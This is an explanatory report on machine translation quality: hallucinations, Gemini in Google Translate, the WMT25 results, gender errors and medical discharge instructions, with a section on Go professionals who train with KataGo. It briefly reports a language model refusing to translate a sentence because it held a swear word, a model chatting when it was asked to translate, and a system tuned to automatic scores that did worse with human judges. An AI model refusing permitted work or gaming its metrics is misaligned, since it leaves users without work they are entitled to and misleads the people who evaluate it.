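| M2M, 1.2 billion weights | 12.5% (1.4%) | 0.11% (0%) | 0.01% (0%) |
| M2M, 12 billion weights | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.03% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| SMaLL100, 330 million weights | 2.4% (0.6%) | 0.06% (0.02%) | 0.01% (0%) |

The averages in the first column are much higher than the medians because a few translation directions did extremely badly. In a separate test without English, the middle M2M network hallucinated on nearly half the sentences when translating from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu. This agrees with Colbath's observation about Maori and Somali, although the 2018 inputs were meaningless text rather than real sentences.

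The hallucinations also included abusive language. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained words from a list of toxic terms, and the same phrases recurred for different source sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches for these phrases in the web data used to build the training set. Translations of medical texts were no more prone to hallucination than translations of Wikipedia.

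SMaLL100 learned from the largest M2M network but had a much lower hallucination rate than that network for languages with little text. Its developers gave every language pair the same amount of training data and used a decoder with three layers instead of twelve. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the shallow decoder forces the network to rely more on the source. However, a translation can stay close to the source and still be bad, and for SMaLL100 a low hallucination rate was only a weak sign of good translation.

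The study's findings about particular products are now out of date, but more recent research still finds the same link with scarce data. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes small networks that learned from a larger one's translations. Giving them several translations of each sentence instead of one usually reduced hallucinations, except from English to Bambara, a West African language, where the larger network performed particularly poorly.

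### Smaller and more plausible additions

Large language models can also translate, but they fail in other ways. Guerreiro and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on slightly altered sentences and found no repetitive loops. Instead, its output was sometimes in the wrong language, contained added text or was a message that an English sentence couldn't be translated into Vietnamese because the sentence was in English.

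In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe the errors they encountered while working for the translation company Language Weaver. The hardest to detect were short additions that fitted the context. For example, the Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea. In Italian, a view of the sea became a breathtaking view, and a large screen became large and bright.

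Human translators found 22 such additions in 197 English-to-Italian translations that the models had produced in 2023. A program trained to estimate translation quality found only 4 of them. Another, which looks for output words with no counterpart in the source, found 17 but also flagged 59 translations without any labelled addition.

A few of these false alarms were good translations. Human translators often add a word to make the meaning clear, and language models sometimes do the same. One model translated "Al's was around the corner" as an Italian sentence about Al's shop, which is what an Italian reader needs. Neither "shop" nor "North Korea" appears in the source, so a detector that only checks whether each translated word has a counterpart there can't distinguish a helpful clarification from a risky guess.

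Vasileva and Sim selected their examples to test detectors, so their counts don't show how often such errors happen. The 2023 rates for M2M don't show this either, because they come from older networks and describe a more extreme kind of error.

### When a person can't read the source

A competent translator who can't make out a passage will usually look something up, as Hofstadter did with the "south study" phrase, or ask the client or mark a gap. Someone who knew Maori would see at once that "dog" repeated 19 times isn't a Maori sentence, because the language doesn't use the letter d.

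A tired human translator may also write a smooth sentence to cover a passage he hasn't understood. None of these studies gave human translators the same damaged or meaningless inputs, so they can't show how often people would bluff. But a translator who bluffs generally knows he is guessing and can say so if asked. The older translation networks had to output some sequence of word pieces and had no way to flag a guess, and a hallucination could read as smoothly as a good translation.

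Language models can produce a comment instead of a translation, but this isn't a reliable sign of trouble translating the text. In the examples that Vasileva and Sim collected, one model declined to translate a sentence because it contained a swear word, while the model that added North Korea to the Dutch text gave no comment.

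## Google Translate on Gemini: what a general language model changes

Google Translate now relies partly on Gemini, Google's general language model, which can do much more than translate. Yao (2025) announced its use for text on 12 December in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*. In her example, a speaker complains that someone "really stole my thunder", and the Spanish translation uses a natural phrase about stealing the limelight instead of translating "thunder" literally.

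| Date | Addition | Where it first became available |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini for text, between English and nearly 20 languages | App and website, US and India |
| December 2025 | Live speech translation through headphones, in a test version | Android app, US, Mexico and India |
| February 2026 | Alternative translations, explanations and follow-up requests | App, US and India |
| June 2026 | A new speech model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Android and iPhone apps, worldwide |

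Google introduced Gemini into its text translation service in stages. heise's *Google integrates AI into Translate and expands learning tool* describes an early test in which Gemini's translations appeared on the Translate website but not yet in Google Search. Google Translate supports more than 200 languages, so the older system presumably still handles most of them.

The February additions let users ask about a translation. According to Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026), the app offers other wordings, explains differences in tone and accepts requests for changes. Using it is closer to working with a human translator than using the 2016 service, which returned a single sentence. But the model also generates the explanations, and they may not describe how it arrived at the translation.

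The speech model starts translating before the speaker has finished and stays a few seconds behind. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes the trade-off between waiting for more context and keeping up. Human interpreters face the same trade-off, because a German speaker may leave the verb until the end of a sentence and nobody can take back words a listener has already heard. People use the feature for more than quick questions. Kapur (2026) reports in *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android* that over a third of live sessions last longer than five minutes.

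### Training, context and instructions

The 2016 network learned only from translated sentences, whereas a general model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, most of which are not translations. Further training teaches it to follow requests. It can learn from ordinary English that "stealing someone's thunder" means taking attention or credit from them, even if the phrase is rare in translated text.

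A general model can also use much more of the surrounding text. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), who collected sentences that machines translate badly, give the example "We looked for a match." The right translation depends on whether the people wanted to light a fire or play a game. The previous sentence may make this clear, but a system that translates one sentence at a time can't use it.

For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) asked language models to translate whole documents at once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did this for 97% of the material, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 95%, and a small Llama model for only 27%. When a model failed or lost the paragraph breaks, the researchers gave it one paragraph at a time.

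Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced about 16.4 million pieces of text during the test, compared with GPT-4.1's 3.5 million, because it wrote out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning step lets a model work through a problem, or try and reject a wording, before it gives a translation. The 2016 decoder had no such step. Kocmi and colleagues don't know how much the reasoning improved Gemini's translations.

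Google's multilingual networks of 2016 took one instruction, a marker for the target language. A general model takes requests in ordinary words, such as to use casual language, but doesn't always follow them. In one example from Zouhar and colleagues, models had to translate "The file could not be saved. Please try again" into German in fewer than 20 characters. A person wrote "Nicht gespeichert." ("Not saved."), which has 18. GPT-5.4 Mini ignored the limit, and Llama 4 Maverick's shortened attempt had 21.

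In February 2026, Translate's new mode sometimes answered text it should have translated, while the older mode did not, according to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026). A product with one narrow purpose can now be built on a general language model, so testing only its translations no longer covers everything it might do.

### General models against dedicated systems

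In its announcement, Google bases its claim of "state-of-the-art" quality on WMT25, the 2025 edition of a yearly comparison of translation systems. Kocmi and colleagues compared 60 systems. Research groups and companies submitted 36, and the organisers added 20 language models, three anonymised online services, and NLLB, a dedicated translation network with an encoder and a decoder.

The texts included news, social media posts, fiction and automatic transcripts of videos. For most of these, a program estimated how hard each document would be to translate, and the organisers kept the hardest. Translation agencies supplied human versions. People then judged the leading systems in 16 language pairs. In 14 of the pairs, they marked each error as minor or major and gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. In the other two, a formula calculated the scores from the marked errors.

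The table shows average scores for some of the translations from English. A dash means that nobody rated the system for that language.

| Into | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Online service B | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 24.1 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 70.3 | 60.2 | – |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 78.0 | – |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 | – |
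| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.2 | – | – |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 53.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1.7 | 67.2 | 75.6 |

Gemini ranked first or tied for first among the machines in 14 of the 16 pairs. The exceptions were Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 scored 77.0, and Chinese. Many systems did badly in Egyptian Arabic because they wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead.

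NLLB is also older and has only 3.3 billion weights, so its low scores don't prove that training on translations alone is a worse method. General and dedicated systems have also become harder to tell apart. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a general model with seven billion weights that its developers trained further for translation. It was statistically level with Gemini in Italian and Korean, and better in Chinese. Most of the submitted systems also started from a language model.

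Shy-hunyuan-MT also came first in nearly every language pair on automatic measures, but it did less well with human judges. Its developers had trained it using similar measures. Google's researchers similarly found in 2016 that training for a higher BLEU score didn't improve human ratings.

WMT25 is only indirect evidence about Google Translate. Kocmi and colleagues tested a Gemini model with reasoning switched on and gave it whole documents to translate. Yao doesn't name the Gemini model that Google Translate uses, and it may be a different one or run under different conditions.

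### Claims of parity with human translators

Claims that machines have matched human translators are older than these models. In 2018 Hassan and colleagues published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk replied the same year, arguing that evaluations should judge whole documents. WMT25 judged whole documents and used only original source texts, because source texts that are themselves translations can distort the results.

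The organisers had human translations for 15 of the 16 language pairs. Gemini scored reliably higher than the human translation in eight pairs and lower in five, with no reliable difference in the other two. Its higher score means little in one of the eight, Maasai (a language of Kenya), because Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6, and several systems had written Swahili instead.

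This is good evidence that a general model can produce translations that annotators rate as highly as an agency's, but weaker evidence that it translates as well as a good professional. Different agencies supplied the human versions, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that these don't go through the editing that a published book or a sworn translation would. In Russian, nine machine systems scored higher than the human translation, which may be due as much to the quality of that translation as to the quality of the machines.

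Gemini's lead over the human translation in Serbian also narrowed when a researcher re-annotated a sample of 40 documents. The official annotators had marked 19.2% of the words in the human translation of these documents as errors, compared with 5.3% in Gemini's. She marked 7.8% and 5.8%. She also marked especially idiomatic passages, and found slightly more of them in the human translation. Her overall scores were almost equal, at 87.4 for Gemini and 86.9 for the human. This is one person's judgement, but it shows how much the results can depend on who marks the errors.

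Annotators often disagree. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) examined data from an earlier WMT comparison in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached only 0.51 on where the errors were and 0.10 on which passages had none. WMT25 averaged roughly 400 judgements per system in each pair, so random disagreements largely cancel out, but a preference that most annotators share does not.

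Marking errors may also miss what makes a translation good. Fiction scored highest in WMT25, although many people would expect it to be the hardest to translate. Kocmi and colleagues suggest two reasons: the stories were easier than the other texts, which a program had selected for difficulty, and a translation without errors can score well even if it loses the author's voice. Such a score would not reflect Hofstadter's complaint about "soulless text".

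Zouhar and colleagues list the findings of the 2026 comparison, WMT26, as forthcoming, but reproduce one of its passages. In it, a speaker says that "he", apparently a racehorse, was "travelling beautifully". Google Translate used the Czech verb for going on a journey, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that he ran beautifully. A human judge gave Google's version 70% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 100%, but an automatic metric scored Google's higher, at 86.0% to 83.2%.

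### Collecting the sentences that machines get wrong

As average scores rise, ordinary test sets reveal less about the remaining errors. Zouhar and colleagues therefore built the Last Translation Benchmark, released in September 2026, entirely from examples that most leading systems fail. The first version has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages, most of them short texts and a few of them images, audio or video.

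A contributor enters a source text and a correct translation. The platform shows translations by up to ten systems, and the contributor writes one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy. Gemini 3.1 Pro checks each translation against each rule. The example qualifies only if the human translation passes and at most two of the machine translations do. A second contributor, fluent in both languages, then checks that the errors matter and that an expert human translator could succeed with the same information.

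The rules make errors easier to detect. A model that misses a clue while translating may miss it again when judging the translation, but it can usually answer a specific question about the clue. Zouhar and colleagues also asked 22 people to rate translations of 317 examples, first without seeing the rules and then with them. The table shows these ratings beside the pass rates, which Google's Gemma 4 model determined on a subset of 911 texts, chosen mainly because they were the hardest.

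| Translator | Passed every rule | Human rating without rules | Human rating with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 99.1% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2% | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 39.4 | 27.7 |
| NLLB | 2.0% | – | – |

The systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever model did the checking. Across six checkers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate ranged from 37.4% to 43.8%, and Google Translate's from 1.1% to 3.7%. Zouhar and colleagues don't say whether they tested the older version of Google Translate or the one that uses Gemini, so we can't tell from its low pass rate how much Gemini has improved the service.

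The human pass rate is high because every human translation had to pass before the example could enter the collection, so the ratings are a fairer comparison. People rated the human translations only 4.4 points above Gemini's without the rules, but 22.7 points above when they had them. Some of the errors are evidently easy to overlook, or seemed less important to the raters than to the person who wrote the rule.

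In another test, the researchers gave the models the rules before asking them to translate, and the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate reached only 12.9%. This suggests that the models often fail to notice difficulties they could handle. But some rules give away the answer, such as that "babka" means a pastry in the sentence being translated, so part of the improvement comes from the extra information.

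### Why the pass rates don't describe everyday quality

Despite its 44% pass rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro may correctly translate most of what people give it. Suppose that, out of 10,000 everyday sentences, one system mistranslates 100 and another mistranslates 1,000, with 50 sentences that both get wrong. If contributors collect only those 50, both systems score 0%, although one translates 99% of the everyday sentences correctly and the other 90%.

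Like Hofstadter's test sentences, the benchmark can show that a kind of error exists but not how common it is, which is why Zouhar and colleagues call it a stress test. Contributors made an average of ten attempts before they had a valid example, but this can't be turned into an error rate because they could reword the same sentence several times.

The selection also affects comparisons between systems. Contributors could see the outputs of Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol while they searched for errors, so the collection contains more of these systems' mistakes than a neutral search would have found. But 19 of the 29 systems in the results never appeared on the platform and also did badly, so the difficulties aren't all peculiar to the systems contributors saw.

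### What the difficult examples have in common

Two linguists developed categories from some of the examples, and a language model then labelled the rest. An example can have several labels.

| Source of difficulty | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a culture, its slang or its conventions | 2,329 | A Korean shopkeeper politely calls an elderly customer "grandmother", and most systems write "Grandma", as if they were related |
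| Choosing the right sense or style | 1,861 | Most systems translate an academic "paper" into German as the material, *Papier* |
| Differences between languages or dialects | 1,598 | An Italian asks how to say *formaggio* in English, and most systems write "How do you say cheese in English?" |
| Figurative or playful language | 1,437 | In Catalan, a new employee who is "a melon to open" is an unknown quantity, but one system called him "a bad egg" |
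| Limits on the input or output | 325 | The German error message must have fewer than 20 characters |
| Unusual wording | 318 | A sentence without vowels must stay without vowels in German |

Many of these examples would be easy for a bilingual person. To translate the cheese question, the translator only has to notice what the speaker wants to know. Hofstadter found this kind of common knowledge missing in 2018, and general models still sometimes fail to apply it. Other examples are puzzles that people rarely meet outside a test. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that the competitive format encouraged some contributors to submit rare constructions.

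### Two nurses and a men's record

One of the simplest examples is translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. The English word "nurse" can refer to a man or a woman, but the usual Czech word, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". The Czech words for "two" and "new" also change with gender, so the translator has to choose between *dvě nové* for women and *dva noví* for men.

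The end of the sentence shows that the nurses are men, because only men can hold a men's record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated them as women. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol added a word to make clear that they are nurses, while Google's sentence could also mean two new sisters. The human translator wrote *dva noví zdravotníci*, two new male health workers. This is less specific about their job, but it passes because the rule checks only gender.

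These systems had the whole sentence from the start, so they can't have failed for lack of information. A live interpreter, by contrast, might have to choose a form of "two" before hearing "men's".

A likely explanation is that the usual translation outweighed the clue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Czech texts about two new nurses use the feminine 98% of the time, or odds of 49 to 1. If a model takes "men's" to multiply the odds of male nurses by ten, the odds of the feminine fall to 4.9 to 1, which is still a probability of 83%. A person who understands the sentence treats the clue as decisive, however rare male nurses are. Similarly, Leela's chess network did not treat a forced checkmate as decisive. Nobody has reported the probabilities that the three translation systems calculated, so this explanation is a guess.

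### Earlier measurements of gender errors

Researchers have worked on such errors since at least 2018, when Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way published *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*. WMT25 included a test by Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski that uses 1,000 first-person English product reviews to measure which gender a system chooses when the source gives no clue. In Russian, "I bought" is *kupil* if the reviewer is a man and *kupila* if she is a woman, and Serbian makes a similar distinction.

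The score runs from −100, if every translated review reads as though a woman wrote it, to 100, if every one reads as though a man did. Most systems used masculine forms more often, and none used feminine forms more often overall. Seven systems for each language scored between −10 and 10, which counts as balanced. Systems that translated well in general weren't always balanced. In Russian, GPT-4.1 was among the top five for quality but came 16th in the gender test.

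Even the balanced systems were biased in particular product categories. A hypothetical system that scored 60 on reviews of tools and −60 on reviews of cosmetics would average zero while guessing from a stereotype almost every time. This pattern explains the nurse translations better than a general preference for the masculine does, because the systems chose the gender that people associate with the job. But the sentence about the nurses has only one right answer, while either gender can be right for an anonymous reviewer. A human translator of the reviews would also have to guess, ask or find a neutral wording.

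## Professional Go players who train with AI programs

Professional Go players take advice from programs that give no reasons, but they can test it on a board, whereas someone who relies on a translation often can't judge whether it is right. Players have been testing such advice for almost ten years. Leela, the first AI-powered Go program open to the public, appeared in February 2017, less than a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. According to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), it is now practically impossible to compete as a professional without such a program.

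### What the program shows

When a player loads a game into a program such as KataGo, the program marks a few good moves on the board and gives each one's estimated chance of winning and expected continuation. *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, an article in the Korean newspaper 세계일보, describes how professionals build their study around the "blue spot", the move with the highest chance of winning, and try to work out why it is best.

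Suppose the program gives move A a 54% chance of winning and move B, which the player chose, 46%. The player learns that B was a mistake, but not why. A human teacher might explain that B leaves a group of stones open to attack. To discover this from the program, the player has to play B, look at the opponent's best reply, and try different answers until the problem becomes clear.

In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who studies this way. Morse might predict that changing the order of moves will gain half a point. If KataGo's estimate falls by three points instead, he has to find out what was wrong with his theory. A reader commenting on an essay by Karlsson points out that such questioning can help even if players mainly learn to recognise patterns, because it gives them many relevant examples in a short time.

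Morse also explains that players like KataGo in particular because people judge a game by counting points, and KataGo estimates the final margin as well as the chance of winning, which earlier programs did not. It also uses the margin to choose its moves, so unlike AlphaGo, it doesn't give away points when it is ahead.

### Better moves in the opening

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019 with a program's best moves. Before the Go program Leela was released, the professionals' moves gave them a lower chance of winning than the program's, by 2.47 percentage points on average. The gap then shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30%. The worst mistake in a game also shrank by four to seven percentage points. Younger players improved more than older ones, and the gains were largest early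 in the game. The study evidently leaves out most of each game, since the number of moves works out at exactly 30 per game.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, covered a much longer period, with more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision and scored its quality as

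quality = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the player's move)

If KataGo's move wins 55% of the time and the player's wins 52%, the player's move gets a quality score of 97. After allowing for differences between players, the researchers found that the quality of moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the collection. The novelty index is 60 minus that move's number, so a game that departs from all earlier ones at move 10 scores 50. The index jumped after 2016, even though it should slowly fall as the collection grows, because there are more earlier games to match.

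The next table combines the two measures and shows the estimated quality of moves, in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman programs existed.

| Type of move | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves but are now almost as good. Shin and colleagues suggest that superhuman programs encouraged players to try new moves, and that this may have improved their decisions. But each game has only one first new move among as many as 60, so the extra improvement in that move directly accounts for less than 2% of the total improvement. Experimenting may also have helped players in ways these figures don't measure.

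Neither study had a comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Still, quality had been flat for so long that it would be a strange coincidence if something else had caused the rise just then. A more serious problem is that KataGo was used to score the moves. Players who have studied with KataGo may share some of its mistakes, which would then be scored as good moves.

### Learning or memorising?

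Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved simply by memorising the programs' moves. When they left out the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of all moves in their data, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Players also played better between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had become unique by move 21. They also improved at replying to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, which would cut short a memorised sequence.

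The researchers tested the rise in novelty in similar ways. It appeared even among new moves that KataGo would not have chosen, and it hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the collection, treating those moves as if they had been played just before 2016.

Shin and colleagues conclude that memorising can't be the whole explanation. Their tests support that conclusion, but players could still be memorising a lot. The whole-board position can be new even when one corner follows a memorised sequence, sometimes for more than 50 moves. Players can also memorise the program's second choice, or its response to a common mistake.

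The study covers only the first 60 moves, because earlier research had found that players learned from AI mainly in that stage of the game. In *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a Go teacher argues that play after move 60 has not improved at all and that professionals copy openings without understanding them. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues that the data of Shin and colleagues show only a minimal effect on human performance.

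If players had absorbed general principles from the programs, their middle game would probably have improved too, so a lack of improvement there would be evidence that they had not. But it could have other causes. Openings recur, so players get many chances to use what they have studied, whereas every middle game is different. Win rates are also a poor measure once one side is far ahead. Losing two points may greatly lower a player's chances in an even game but have almost no effect when the player leads by thirty.

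### Are openings more alike?

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of Michelle Kim's article in MIT Technology Review, reports that AI has made centuries-old openings obsolete, and that many players and fans find the new ones uniform and repetitive. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, chooses the same move as AI more than 37% of the time. The average for professionals is 28.5%, according to the blog Live in the Future, which attributes the figure to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League.

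These figures are not comparable with the 40% that Shin and colleagues found, because that study counted only the first 60 moves of each game, and the share of matching moves depends on the program and its settings. A direct comparison would wrongly suggest that the average professional since 1950 has played more like a machine than Shin Jin-seo does. A matching move also doesn't prove that a player copied the program, since many positions have one obvious move.

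The rise in novelty doesn't show whether openings have become more uniform either. Suppose professionals used to choose among 20 openings and now choose among five new ones. Their games would depart from historical games earlier, at least at first, but they would also be more alike. But if everyone copied the same long sequences, the first new move would soon come later in each game, which is the opposite of what Shin and colleagues found. A direct test would measure how evenly players spread their choices each year, as McGrath and colleagues did for first moves in chess. None of these studies of Go did that, so the claim that openings have become uniform rests mainly on people's impressions.

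Games may also diverge after similar openings. An official of the Korean Go association told 세계일보 that programs have contributed to more fighting in the centre of the board. Players follow the program's line until they can no longer keep up with it, and a fight often starts there. Morse thinks professionals rely less on exact sequences than before AI. He thinks they learned from KataGo that they can break off almost any standard sequence to play elsewhere if the rest of the board justifies it.

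### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo's three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026 give some idea of how a professional plays once his preparation runs out. He started each game with two stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

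KataGo's second move in the first game was an unusual approach to a corner. Shin Jin-seo thought it was probably a mistake worth about one point, but he told Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that it made a month of preparation "useless". He lost the lead around move 103 and resigned after 245 moves. Morse says the strange move led Shin to believe KataGo was trying to exploit him, so he played too defensively and later too aggressively. The surprise may therefore have done more harm than just depriving him of a memorised answer.

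In the second game, Shin Jin-seo steered KataGo into a corner sequence that professionals have studied since AlphaGo popularised it. He played it without a mistake, and it settled about a quarter of the board. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the sequence lasted 53 moves. A human opponent who knew how well he had prepared might have avoided it, but KataGo chooses moves without accounting for what its opponent has memorised.

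Shin Jin-seo then had to think for himself. Before the match he had promised to avoid fighting, but at move 102 he cut KataGo's central group in two. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* credits this move with securing his advantage, and he won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points, so he gave up only about 7 points of his initial lead in 221 moves.

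These wins show that he could play extremely well beyond his memorised moves, but they don't show that training with programs made this possible. Park Jung-sang, a professional commentator, believes it did, saying in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult if people hadn't spent ten years learning from AI. Shin Jin-seo was more cautious and said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. According to Morse, the organisers had turned down settings that would have made KataGo play more aggressively in a handicap game.

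### Access to a strong teacher

Ambitious players used to depend on stronger people to play against them and review their games. For an American like Morse, that probably meant going to Asia, but now he can consult KataGo at home. Digital Watch reports that women, whom elite male training circles historically excluded, have used AI to catch up, and that several have reached the finals of major international tournaments for the first time. Wider access to training is a plausible reason, but a few finals are too little evidence to tell how much of the change it explains.

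Lee Sedol said in a public discussion that differences in how well professionals understand AI have widened the gaps between them (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). He estimated that a player who understood about three in ten of a program's moves could be among the very best.

Some teachers worry that pupils now get answers too easily. Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about 30 young players in Seoul, says in 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* that they may lose the ability to think for themselves and end up solving only problems they already know. One of his pupils, aged 17, calls AI a source of model answers but says applying the ideas matters more. Players also study in groups less than they used to, and 세계일보 reports that a long-established professional study group has lost its basis.

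The teacher on LessWrong saw an extreme version of this at an online school for amateurs. By the teacher's estimate, about half the pupils had secretly used a program in at least one practice game, although there were no prizes. Many felt they were still making their own decisions. A move can seem obvious once the program has shown it, even to someone who could never have found it. These are one teacher's impressions of amateurs, and professionals have more chances to discover which moves they can't find themselves because they must play tournament games without help.

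Lee Sedol has expressed both regret and optimism. Digital Watch reports his view that Go used to be an art form and that players have lost the art to rote imitation. In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he says that AI changed the nature of the game. But in *8 years later* (2024), on Google's website, Lee wrote that students can learn far more by studying games played by AI. In September 2026, he said that after years of study, professionals understood the programs much better and had begun to play a distinctively human kind of Go again. He may have changed his mind, or he may see imitation as a stage that the best players can move past. Shin Jin-seo has also said that he now wants to play Go that he can explain.

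### Advice that players can test

Professionals have good reason to trust KataGo because it plays much better than they do. If they doubt a recommendation, they can test it by playing it out to see who wins, though this kind of test has limits. A bad recommendation would lose them a game at most.

If KataGo plays both sides, they share the same blind spots, such as its misjudgement of rings. Games against people or other programs provide a more independent check, but can only expose large errors. Suppose a player tries two moves in 5,000 games each, and wins about half of them. Differences due to luck alone will usually stay within

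2 × √(0.25/5,000 + 0.25/5,000) = 0.02

or two percentage points. A real difference of one point could easily go unnoticed, and no professional will play 10,000 games from the same position. For small differences, players mostly have to take the program's word. They can sometimes disagree with good reason, though. Morse says that Shin Jin-seo has pointed out KataGo recommendations that he considers wrong in commentaries on his own games.

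The best move for KataGo may also be a poor choice for a person. Suppose KataGo gives move A a 60% chance of winning and move B 57%. After A, the player must find four difficult moves, with a 90% chance of finding each, and missing any of them reduces the chance of winning to 30%. The player will find all four about 66% of the time, so A's real chance of winning is

0.66 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.50

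If B is easy to follow up, it is the better move for this player, although the program ranks it lower.

Advice is usually much harder to test outside games. Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. In most other work, chance affects the result and people may disagree about what counts as success. A Go player can also return to a position and try another move, but a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

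The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu suggests in Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* that a program flagging a scan as possible cancer could lead a clinician to look more closely and become a better doctor. A biopsy can show whether the program was right. But if the program and the doctor both miss a tumour, they may not find out for years, and the patient may die as a result.

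Professionals also have to play tournament games without the program, so they soon find out how much they have understood. A doctor who always has an AI program's assessment on the screen may never be tested in this way.

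## Machine translation in hospitals, asylum cases and policing

A Go player who doubts KataGo's advice can test it by playing it out on a board. A doctor who uses Google Translate to write to a Chinese-speaking patient has no similar test. Neither the doctor nor the patient can read the other's language, so a fluent mistake looks like a good translation to both. Someone who reads both languages could notice the mistake, but people often use machine translation because no such person is available.

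### Emergency discharge instructions in 2019 and 2021

Patients who leave an American emergency department receive written instructions about their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up appointments. Many hospitals have standard leaflets in several languages, but no quick way to translate what a doctor has typed for one patient. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) tested Google's neural system on 100 sets of these typed instructions, which contained 647 sentences. Bilingual translators translated the output back into English, and clinicians judged whether each sentence was accurate and how much harm any error could do.

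Google Translate was accurate for 92% of the sentences in Spanish and 81% in Chinese. Errors in 15 of the Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 of the Chinese ones (8%) could have caused significant harm. The risk for each patient is higher, because an instruction had about 6.5 sentences on average. If p is the share of harmful sentences and they occur independently, then

chance of at least one harmful sentence = 1 − (1 − p)^6.5

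This gives about 14% for Spanish and 40% for Chinese. The true figures would be lower if harmful errors cluster in a few instructions. The researchers deliberately included many medication changes, so ordinary instructions may be safer.

One doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning that the patient should stop taking it until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In Spanish this became an instruction to keep the medicine, and in Chinese an instruction to keep taking it. Clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. Another doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and "stain" was translated as a patch in Spanish and a spot in Chinese. An English reader would probably correct the typing error without thinking. In both languages, sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes had about 2.6 times the odds of being translated inaccurately.

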